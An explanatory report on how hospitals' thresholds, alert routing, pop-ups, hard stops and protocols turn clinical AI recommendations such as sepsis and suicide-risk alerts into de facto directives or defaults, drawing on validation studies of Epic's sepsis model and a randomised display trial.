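# How hospital deployment and interface design turn clinical AI recommendations into directives or defaults

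## How an AI recommendation reaches a clinician, and what makes it binding

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives hospital staff advice about a particular patient. Most of it appears inside the electronic health record (EHR), the program in which staff read the chart, write notes and place orders. Some CDS follows fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Other CDS uses machine-learning models to estimate from the record how likely a patient is to have a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists a broad range of forms, including alerts, reminders, sets of orders for a given condition, patient summaries, documentation templates and help with diagnosis. How free a clinician is to reject the advice depends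 a good deal on what the hospital has built around the model, though hospitals generally describe the advice as optional.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a dispute over a sepsis alert, as described by Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago, Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and a sepsis alert appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to follow the protocol, which was to take the woman to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of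 the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on a specific case, but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

This is one man's account, and its published versions differ. In an earlier version, in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened, and there is no mention of dopamine. Scientific American attributes the flag to an AI system, Euronews only to the hospital's computer system, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the alert's developer as unknown. The flag may therefore have come from a learned model or from a few rules.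 The account doesn't establish how often such incidents happen or that the fluids would have harmed her, but it illustrates how an alert can become an order. In both versions, the software only raised a flag, a protocol called for treatment in response, and a supervisor ordered that treatment.

### From the chart to the bedside

An early sepsis alert for emergency departments was simple enough to show most of the steps between an AI recommendation and a clinician. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes how staff entered data during routine care and software copied it to a separate research system. That system calculated a probability of sepsis from the data in the record 60 minutes after the patient arrived. If the probability reached 0.05, the system sent a page and an email to the charge nurse "for clinical consideration and action".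 Hospitals now often add an on-screen alert, a ready-made order, a written protocol and a log of responses. The clinician at the bedside seldom makes the decisions about these features.

The developer chooses which data the model uses. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a model that continuously monitors more than 150 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications and medical history. All of these come from the patient's record. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Hart learned of the catheter by looking at the patient. Neither news account makes clear whether the woman's kidney failure was also in her record at that moment.

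The model uses the data to compute a score, usually a number between 0 and 1. The developer makes decisions at this step too, including when the software should produce no alert. The model in Fortune's account sends no notification if another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence.

A risk score cannot bind a clinician until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a patient. Control over the threshold often passes from the developer to the hospital. For the early emergency-department alert, the team settled on 0.05 after clinicians reviewed individual cases over two months in 2009. This cut-off gave an acceptable balance between detected cases and false alarms. A score of 0.05 did not mean a 5% chance of sepsis, because models of that type (naïve Bayes) are poorly calibrated. Lowering a threshold catches more sick patients but usually reduces the positive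 predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review, argues that the choice of threshold should also depend on how many intensive-care beds and staff are available.

The next step is routing, which determines who receives the flag. Fortune's model notifies emergency nurses, who can relay the information to physicians. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that Duke sent alerts to rapid response nurses because earlier experience suggested that frontline staff already had alert fatigue, meaning that they paid less attention after receiving many alerts of little use. The Colorado Sun reported that UCHealth in Colorado sends flags to a remote centre instead of the ward, and that each nurse there watches as many as 500 patients and can open a chart or look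 into a room by camera before anyone disturbs the bedside team. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 systematic review, treats the choice of recipient as central to implementation and finds that the literature addresses it inconsistently. Routing also affects whether a recommendation reaches a clinician with a superior's authority behind it. Hart heard about the flag from the person in charge of his shift, rather than seeing it on his own screen and weighing it against his own examination.

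The way a recommendation is displayed determines how much of the clinician's attention it takes. An interruptive alert, or pop-up, stops work until the clinician answers or dismisses it, while a passive alert can go unopened. The same advice can take either form. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) built a recommendation for a heart-failure drug both as a pop-up at the moment of ordering and as an item in the sidebar. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* reports that the University of California, San Francisco, chose a coloured alert at the side of the screen for its anaesthesia teams, partly because a pop-up might appear during a serious patient event.

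Papers use different terms and definitions for stronger alerts. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* defines a soft stop as an alert that lets the clinician continue but requires a reason. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term for alerts that block an action outright or allow it only if a third party overrides the block. The narrower definition is better because it distinguishes alerts that block an action from those that only interrupt it.

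Newer tools built on large language models replace the alert with a conversation. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians think aloud as they worked through written cases. With free-text chat, the clinicians tended to scan the answer, pick out one confirming cue and move on. When the same kind of reasoning appeared as a visual layout, they inspected and criticised it more. A small study of written cases is weak evidence about behaviour on a real ward, but it suggests that display also affects how carefully clinicians check a conversational tool's answers.

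Many alerts also include an order. In the EHR sold by Epic, these are usually best practice advisories (BPAs), which show advice and often offer an order to sign. The hospital's EHR team decides whether to include the order, and sometimes gets it wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a faulty alert that was meant to get nurses to request a suicide assessment but included no way to request one. Another prompted physicians to verify a new patient's home medications before the pharmacists had done their part. Both alerts were easy to dismiss but awkward or impossible to follow immediately.

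A hospital protocol sets out in advance what staff do once a flag appears. In one design described in *Alert to Action*, ordering a sepsis panel at Ochsner activates a protocol with a checklist and a timer on the screen. Clinical leaders write these protocols with outside quality measures in mind. *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI*, an American Hospital Association case study by the vendor Mednition, reports that compliance with SEP-1, a federal measure of sepsis care, rose from 54% to 90% at a hospital that paired an AI triage flag with a nurse-led protocol. The vendor has an interest in the result, the flag and protocol were used together so their effects can't be separated, and compliance doesn't measure survival. Still, the increase shows what a hospital may hope to gain by tying a flag to a fixed response.

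A protocol can also bind clinicians without prescribing any treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, but that policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with care teams. These statements can both be true, because the policy lets nurses make decisions about treatment but not about whether an alert warrants a visit.

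The last step is recording the clinician's response. Clinicians routinely override alerts, meaning they dismiss them or depart from their advice. An older estimate cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* put the override rate for drug safety alerts between 49 and 96%. The hospital decides whether the EHR requires a reason for an override, who reads the log and for what purpose. In the interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it functioned as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or react to safety events. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change care, improve outcomes and gain acceptance. By the administrators' standard, an override can look like a lapse by the clinician, while by the clinicians'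 standard, many overrides are evidence against the alert.

### Directives and defaults

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA interprets this exemption to cover software that informs or influences a clinician's decision, but generally not software that issues a specific "treatment output or directive" or that its maker intends to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. This test concerns the software's intended purpose, but a hospital can buy a product that only flags risk and attach a protocol, a supervisor and an audit to the flag. The flag then becomes a de facto directive, meaning nominal advice deployed so that refusing it burdens the clinician markedly more than following it.

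A default is what happens to the patient if the clinician does nothing. An action default starts care, and an inaction default leaves it unstarted. Defaults are easy to confuse with directives because strong forms of both can produce high compliance, but a default affects clinicians who are busy or have not noticed the recommendation, while a directive affects those who have noticed it and disagree.

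Three questions tell them apart in any deployment: what happens if the clinician does nothing, how much effort each option takes, and who can see when the clinician departs from the recommendation. The first identifies the default, and the other two show how much pressure the clinician faces to accept it. The table applies these questions to five common designs in their usual form, which a hospital can alter.

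| Design | If the clinician does nothing | Effort of each path | Who sees a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive score in a column or sidebar | No care starts | Ignoring it takes none; acting means opening the chart, judging and writing an order | Usually nobody |
| Pop-up | The screen stays blocked and no care starts | Dismissing takes a click, or a typed reason; following takes a signature if the alert offers an order | The EHR logs it; someone may review the log |
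| Pre-selected order | The order goes through when the clinician signs the rest | Following takes none; departing means noticing the order and unticking it | Usually nobody |
| Opt-out referral | The referral goes out | Following takes none; departing means cancelling in time | The service that receives referrals, if it checks |
| Hard stop | The blocked action does not happen | Changing the plan takes little; going ahead is impossible or needs a third party's approval | The third party, necessarily |

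The passive score makes inaction the default and puts almost no pressure on the clinician. The pre-selected order and the opt-out referral make action the default, but neither is much of a directive, since a clinician who objects can opt out quickly and often privately. The hard stop is the clearest directive of the five. A pop-up is close to a passive score, though more annoying, if one click dismisses it, but it approaches a hard stop if the clinician must enter a reason that a manager reads.

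On the screen, Hart's flag had an inaction default, because no fluid would flow until someone hung the bag. By the time the flag reached him, the protocol had reversed that default, so fluids would start unless somebody objected, and objecting meant refusing a supervisor face to face. Euronews reported that National Nurses United, the largest US nursing union, wants nurses protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice, a demand that concerns the third question.

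### When departing is worth the trouble

A simple rule puts these pieces together. It is an illustration, not a finding about how clinicians think. Call the path that takes least effort and draws least notice the easy path. A clinician leaves it only if

p × H > k

where p is the chance, in the clinician's estimation, that the easy path is wrong for this patient, H is the harm that leaving it would avoid, and k is the cost to the clinician of departing. The clicks, the phone call, the argument and the later explanation all go into k.

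In this example with invented numbers, a protocol calls for a treatment whenever a patient is flagged, and giving that treatment is the easiest option. A mistaken treatment does 100 units of harm. Five flagged patients differ only in how doubtful the treatment looks at the bedside.

| Patient | p | p × H | k = 2 (one click) | k = 10 (typed reason and a call) | k = 30 (open refusal of a supervisor) |
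|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 | Treats | Treats | Treats |
| B | 0.03 | 3 | Departs | Treats | Treats |
| C | 0.08 | 8 | Departs | Treats | Treats |
| D | 0.20 | 20 | Departs | Departs | Treats |
| E | 0.50 | 50 | Departs | Departs | Departs |

As k rises from 2 to 30, departures fall from four to one. The expected harm from mistaken treatment (the sum of p × H over the patients treated) rises from 1 unit to 12 and then to 32. The model, its threshold and its PPV are the same in all three columns. In this example, Hart's case corresponds to patient E, and a nurse with a vaguer worry, facing the same charge nurse, would have given the fluids.

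The rule also applies when the easy path is to leave a passive score unopened. If there is a 4% chance that this is wrong, with the same 100 units at stake, p × H is 4. When acting means finding the score, reading the chart and building an order from scratch, k might be 6, which is more than 4, so the patient goes untreated. Placing a ready order beside the score lowers k to 1, and the clinician acts.

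The rule also does not imply that a high k is bad. It leaves out the harm done by departing when the advice was right, and clinicians misjudge p. If most departures from a recommendation are oversights or habits, a hospital that makes departing harder will help its patients. Whether it has helped them depends on the quality of the advice and of the objections to it, which the compliance rate does not measure.

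The rule also separates two explanations for compliance that people often confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The FDA says it leads to errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act for lack of a prompt), and that urgency makes it worse because there is no time to consider other information. In the rule, automation bias lowers the clinician's estimate of p, but k can stay high without it. Hart did not believe the flag after he saw the catheter, yet he was under just as much pressure, and training nurses to be sceptical would not have reduced that pressure.

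McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) formalise a similar distinction in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a recommendation can change what a decision-maker believes. It can also make them reluctant to depart from it, because they fear audits or backlash, or because people feel losses more sharply when measured against a recommended course. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to skip a test, where F is the loss from a needless test and M is the loss from a missed illness. A doctor who minimises expected loss skips the test when the probability of illness is at most F / (F + M). If the doctor also faces a personal penalty, Δ, for skipping the test against the algorithm's advice and turning out wrong, the cut-off falls to F / (F + M + Δ). With invented values of F = 1, M = 9 and Δ = 10, it drops from 10% to 5%, and every patient whose probability falls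 between the two gets a test that the doctor would otherwise have judged unnecessary.

The penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is narrower than k because it falls only on departures that prove mistaken, whereas an argument with a charge nurse is the same burden whoever is right. Even so, people in the model follow recommendations too often, which wastes the private information they brought to the decision. In Hart's case, that information was the catheter. McLaughlin and Spiess derive two remedies for the algorithm's designer. One is to issue the hard-to-refuse recommendation less often. The other is to give no recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain, so that the clinician decides without a penalty attached to either choice. These results are theoretical, use no hospital data, and take the penalty as given, though a hospital could also lower it directly.

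## Thresholds, exclusions and recipients: deciding who is flagged and who is told

Before an alert reaches a clinician, other people have chosen the score at which it fires, the wards and patients it skips, how soon it can fire again for the same patient, and whose screen or phone it goes to. These settings determine how many alerts arrive and how many of them are wrong, and so how much reason a clinician has to believe any single one. Some hospitals first test the settings by running the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to staff.

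Positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity describe the result. PPV is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Raising the threshold cannot increase sensitivity, because it only removes flags. Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged, can be high even when PPV is low. If 3% of patients have sepsis and the system wrongly flags 10% of the others, specificity is 90%, but there are at least three false flags for every true one.

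### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The most closely studied example is a sepsis model that Epic supplies with its EHR. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital picks the score that triggers an alert.

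Saint Louis University Hospital set the alert threshold for Epic's model at 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards (Aquino 2019, in the magazine CAP Today). Its previous alert used the SIRS criteria, a short list of abnormal signs such as fever and a fast pulse, and nearly every arriving patient met them. Epic reported that the new model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, was 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40.

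The results at Michigan Medicine were worse. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) retrospectively examined 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (about 7%). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. This meant a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%, as Habib (2021) noted in a commentary.

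Per 1,000 hospitalisations, these counts come to about 66 with sepsis, of which the model flagged 22 and missed 44. It also flagged 159 without sepsis, so about seven in eight flags were wrong. The absence of a flag was hardly more informative, since about 5.4% of unflagged patients had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

Even some of the 22 true flags gave clinicians no new information. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, which is about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations, or one useful flag in every 38.

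Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration with a low threshold. It said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess more patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one that produces fewer false positives. Epic said each health system has to balance false positives against missed cases "for each type of user". It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

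Epic's point about recipients is reasonable, but its reply addresses only half of the problem. A higher threshold would have reduced the 159 false flags but increased the 44 misses. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that Michigan Medicine had adopted the threshold of 6 and that it was within Epic's suggested range.

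The study also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. Different definitions of sepsis may explain some of this gap. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

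Epic later made the opposite complaint about another study. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that a threshold several points above the one most of its customers use would make alerts less timely. The two replies are consistent, since low thresholds produce false alarms and high ones produce late alerts. But together they make it difficult to use a test at any single threshold as evidence against the model, and they leave the hospital responsible for the threshold.

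Two county emergency departments in Houston followed Epic's recommendation to use an alert threshold of 6 for its sepsis model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined all 145,885 adult encounters there in 2023, of which 7,183 had a pop-up alert. The paper counts 550 cases in which sepsis followed within six hours, and reports a positive predictive value (PPV) of 7.6% and a sensitivity of 14.7%. Its timing analysis instead gives 1,126 such cases, which would put the PPV nearer 16%.

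PPV rises to 31.4% if an alert is counted as correct whenever the patient has sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, but that includes late alerts. Half of the 2,253 flagged patients with sepsis already had it when the alert fired, and the median warning time was zero.

### Version 2 and local thresholds

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method (gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision rules), and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had version 1, so the older results are still relevant.

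Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. It performed better than version 1 at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

| Health system | Score giving 60% sensitivity | PPV at that score | Septic encounters excluded for lack of an early blood count |
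|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would get fewer false flags but miss more than the 40% of sepsis cases it misses at a threshold of 14. The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two sites that were purely referral centres with complicated patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* described a similar pattern for version 1, which did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

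The last column of the table reflects an exclusion that Epic recommends. Scores are unreliable in the first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a complete blood count, so the study discarded those scores and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. If these patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. How many patients this exclusion affects depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood.

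### What a missed case is worth

Mass General Brigham in Boston provides figures for two settings of one model in the same patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 silently through 198,494 encounters in 2024. At a threshold of 9, it had a sensitivity of 82% and a PPV of 11%. At the higher threshold that gave 60% sensitivity, PPV was 20%. Converted to 10,000 encounters, these results look roughly like this:

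| | Threshold of 9 | Threshold giving 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 242 | 176 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 52 | 118 |
| False flags | 1,870 | 700 |

Moving to the higher threshold adds 66 missed cases and removes about 1,170 false flags, or roughly 18 false flags for each extra miss. The lower threshold is therefore better only if missing a case is more than about 18 times as bad as a false flag. Someone still has to judge whether it is, because these counts don't measure how bad each error is.

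The cut-off for a doctor deciding whether to skip a test, F / (F + M), also applies to flagging patients, where F is the harm from a false flag and M is the harm from a missed case. If M is 18 times F, flagging is worthwhile for patients whose probability of sepsis is above about 5%. But a hospital can't just enter 5 as its threshold, because version 2's scores, like those of the early emergency-department alert, are not true probabilities. Staff have to use local data to work out what share of patients at each score turn out to have sepsis.

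The burden of a false flag, F, depends on what the hospital requires staff to do in response. If a nurse only has to look at the patient, F is a few minutes of work, and a ratio of 18 to 1 may seem generous. If a protocol starts fluids and antibiotics, F includes unnecessary treatment and any harm it causes. A threshold chosen for a quick check is too low for starting treatment, so a hospital that adds a protocol to an existing alert ought to reconsider the threshold. Dutta and colleagues found that the model offered a net benefit only at low cut-offs, where false positives matter little. They warned that sensitive thresholds could lead to overtreatment of the majority who do not have sepsis.

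Hospitals seldom state how many false alarms they will accept for each true one, but their targets imply a ratio. For the early emergency-department alert that paged the charge nurse, clinicians wanted a sensitivity of 80% and fewer than 15 false positives a day, according to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*. The department saw 352 encounters with sepsis in 15 months, or less than one a day. At the limit of both targets, clinicians would have accepted about 24 false alarms for each true one.

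The people who set an alert threshold may not bear the consequences of both missed cases and false alarms. Epic had fixed the model that Ochsner used, but Ochsner chose local cut-points for it. A committee making such a choice may prefer too many alerts to too few when others have to answer them, because a missed case can lead to an inquiry, while a false alarm usually takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and is recorded only in the log.

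### Exclusions and repeat alerts

Exclusions remove patients for whom an alert would be useless or misleading. Partners Sepsis Collaborative's *PHS Sepsis Best Practice Alert (BPA) Criteria and Logic* gives the rules for sepsis alerts at Partners, the Boston system now named Mass General Brigham. The alerts do not fire in intensive care, where staff already watch everyone closely, or within 24 hours of surgery, or for patients with orders for comfort care only. The lowest of three alert levels requires more abnormal signs on a ward than in the emergency department, because ward patients are sicker to begin with.

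The Partners rules also make an exception for patients with end-stage kidney disease. A high creatinine level, normally a sign of a failing organ, does not count towards their sepsis alert because theirs is always high. Low blood pressure still counts, so a dialysis patient like the one Hart examined would trigger the alert if she also had a marker of possible infection. The exception makes the alert more accurate, but nothing in these criteria would warn staff that giving her fluids could be unsafe.

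Rule-based alerts have no score to adjust, but the choice of criteria serves as a threshold. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* (2014) describes a Cerner-based alert that required at least two SIRS criteria and a sign of shock. Reviewers confirmed sepsis in 355 of 795 flagged patients, a PPV of 44.7%. This is far better than the SIRS alert in Saint Louis, which nearly everyone triggered, but a patient with signs of shock is already very ill. The study could not calculate sensitivity because it reviewed only a sample of the patients without alerts, so it is unknown how many cases the stricter rule missed.

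Rules about whether an alert fires again for the same patient can affect workload even more than the threshold does. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) applied a suicide-attempt prediction model to a year of mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. There were 1.4 million visits, and the median patient had 11. They counted how many visits a day across the region would produce an alert.

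| Visits that trigger an alert | Median alerts a day, all visits | Median alerts a day, first visits only |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at or above the 95th percentile | 162 | 2 |
| Risk at or above the 99th percentile | 14 | 0 |
| Risk at or above the 99.5th percentile | 4 | 0 |

With the alert threshold at the 95th percentile, the model had a sensitivity of 41% and a positive predictive value of 6.4%, so about 10 of the 162 daily alerts would precede a suicide attempt within 90 days. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile cuts the workload by more than 90%. Clinics could instead keep the lower threshold and alert only at a patient's first visit, which cuts the workload by almost 99%, but they would then get no alert about a patient whose risk rose after that visit.

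Sepsis alerts have the same problem over hours instead of months. A score recalculated every 15 minutes can cross the threshold dozens of times, so hospitals often silence an alert for a while after it fires. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours and found that this substantially reduced their number, but the share that were wrong stayed high.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious drawback, which is that most alerts were false. The preprint evaluated the general, untuned form of version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, using a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for initial evaluation. When each hospitalisation was counted once, PPV was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. When each prediction was judged by whether sepsis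 followed within eight hours, PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUC for these individual predictions was 0.62, and muting alerts for eight hours reduced it to 0.53, close to chance.

Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which silences later alerts when they would be most useful. The result probably underestimates how well the alert works in hospitals where the first alert leads staff to watch the patient more closely, since they need no second prompt. It is a fair description of hospitals where someone dismisses the first alert and moves on.

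As a partial remedy, Partners suppresses further alerts of the same or a lower level for 48 hours after someone acknowledges one, but still lets higher-level alerts through. A patient who goes from suspicious signs to septic shock will therefore trigger a new alert, while one who stays at the same level for two days will not.

Clinicians may not know that their response to an alert affects whether it appears again. At Penn State Hershey Medical Center, a Cerner sepsis alert appears whenever a provider opens the chart of an adult who meets its criteria. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that documenting a reason against treatment or signing the suggested orders silences the alert for a time, but none of the on-screen options mentions this. A doctor who just opens the chart to keep working will see the alert again. If the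 silence also applies to colleagues, a doctor who gives a reason may unknowingly turn off the alert for them.

### Silent running

A silent trial lets a hospital count flags and misses before clinicians have to respond to alerts. It also avoids a source of bias. Researchers often define sepsis partly by whether clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a live alert encourages clinicians to order both, which can make the alert look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study of live alerts, though they found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after version 2 replaced version 1. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for clinical care.

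Silent trials are most useful before a hospital becomes dependent in this way, but many hospitals skip local testing. Even a good trial can show only how many patients would be flagged, such as the 21% of encounters flagged at a threshold of 9 at Mass General Brigham, and not whether nurses would answer those flags or learn to ignore them. The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. The Boston model's PPV was 6.8% under the definition in the federal SEP-1 quality measure and 11.4% under the research definition on which it was trained. A hospital that tests against one definition and audits its staff against the other will get more apparent false alarms than it planned for.

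MetroHealth in Cleveland also tested the response to the alert. In Siwicki's interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's director of nursing informatics said the hospital first validated version 1 and then randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with the alert. Patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner. This account comes from the vendor. The trial also tested the alert together with a team of physicians and pharmacists who acted on it, so it gives little reason to expect the same result from a pop-up without such a team.

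### Who is told

Epic's advice to set thresholds by type of user follows from weighing the harm of missed cases against the harm of false flags. Suppose that a missed case does 100 units of harm, and that a false flag does 2 units if a remote nurse reads a chart and 10 if a physician breaks off from another patient. With these invented numbers, the cut-off is a risk of about 2% for the nurse and 9% for the physician. Ostermayer and colleagues also suggest testing separate thresholds for nurses and physicians, although the Houston departments showed both groups the same pop-up at the same score.

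Recipients also differ in what they can do. A bedside nurse can examine the patient within minutes but usually has to ask a physician to order antibiotics. A physician can sign the order but may be elsewhere. In Saint Louis, the alert let consulting physicians defer to the treating provider. This was sensible for a specialist who had opened the chart for another reason, but it left the patient waiting for someone else to respond. Staff there answered only about 50 to 60% of alerts within 30 minutes. The Houston pop-up appeared only when a provider opened the chart, so a high score could go unnoticed until then.

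A remote team that reviews alerts before they reach the bedside works much like a higher threshold, except that the team can use information the model lacks. The review *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* includes a study in which an attending physician had to confirm each alert. Specificity rose from 78% to 97.6%, but sensitivity fell from 33.3% to 10.7%. The study had only 84 patients, all aged 70 or over, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show that a reviewer can discard true alerts along with false ones.

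Remote review also makes the alerts that reviewers pass on harder to refuse. A bedside nurse can dismiss a pop-up privately, but has to answer a call from a colleague who has read the chart and, under a policy like Kaiser's, has to visit the patient. The extra pressure is justified if the reviewers screen well, because a larger share of the alerts they pass on will be right. But if they forward nearly everything, the bedside nurse gets the same false alarms as before and has to explain each refusal to another person.

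## Pop-ups, hard stops and wording: the effect of display on compliance

Hospitals that flag the same patients at the same threshold can get very different responses, because clinicians react to how a flag looks as well as to its content. The clearest evidence comes from a trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, which used two displays with the same model and threshold. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in outpatient neurology clinics. Some patients there, such as those with Huntington disease, have a raised risk of suicide, but the clinics had no policy of screening everyone for it.

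### One score, two displays

When a patient checked in, the model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the EHR randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. In one, a pop-up opened and an icon appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's details. In the other, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score". Clinicians who saw only the icon had to hover over it to open the same window, which contained the same advice and options.

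Over six months, the trial randomised 596 of 7,732 visits. Clinicians chose to screen in 121 of the 289 visits with a pop-up (42%) and in 12 of the 307 with only an icon (4%). The researchers had guessed these rates would be 20% and 5% when they planned the trial.

The screening rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up as with the icon. The 18-fold higher rate that Walsh and colleagues describe is actually the odds ratio. The odds of screening were 121 to 168 with the pop-up and 12 to 295 with the icon, a ratio of 17.7. This estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 48.8, partly because so few visits in the icon arm led to screening.

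Clinicians chose to screen by clicking an option in the alert, but the click did not show that they had asked the patient about suicide. Two reviewers read the notes and found a documented assessment after 63 of the 121 pop-up decisions (52%) and 11 of the 12 icon decisions (92%). Some clinicians may have asked without documenting it, and others may have clicked just to dismiss the alert. Counting only documented assessments narrows the gap to 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the icon, about a sixfold difference.

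In the same clinics a year earlier, notes recorded a suicide risk assessment in 64 of 832 comparable visits (8%), twice the rate in the icon arm. The two counts may not be comparable, so the difference does not establish that the icon was worse than no alert. The trial's figures cover assessments that followed a decision recorded in the alert, while the earlier figure came from searching all the notes for phrases such as "denied SI" (suicidal ideation).

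The trial can't show whether the extra screening helped anyone, because the records contained no suicide attempts or episodes of suicidal thoughts in either arm in the 30 days after these visits. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so accurate predictions would have meant about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Records miss some attempts, but a count of zero suggests that the model overestimated the risk in these clinics, where the pop-up still raised compliance.

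The trial's setting also limits what hospitals can infer about their wards. Its 71 clinicians saw about four pop-ups each in six months, so they had little chance to develop alert fatigue. A ward nurse who gets four in a morning might respond quite differently. Even with so few alerts, the clinicians declined or ignored the advice in 58% of visits with a pop-up. Neither display made screening the default, which an opt-out referral would do.

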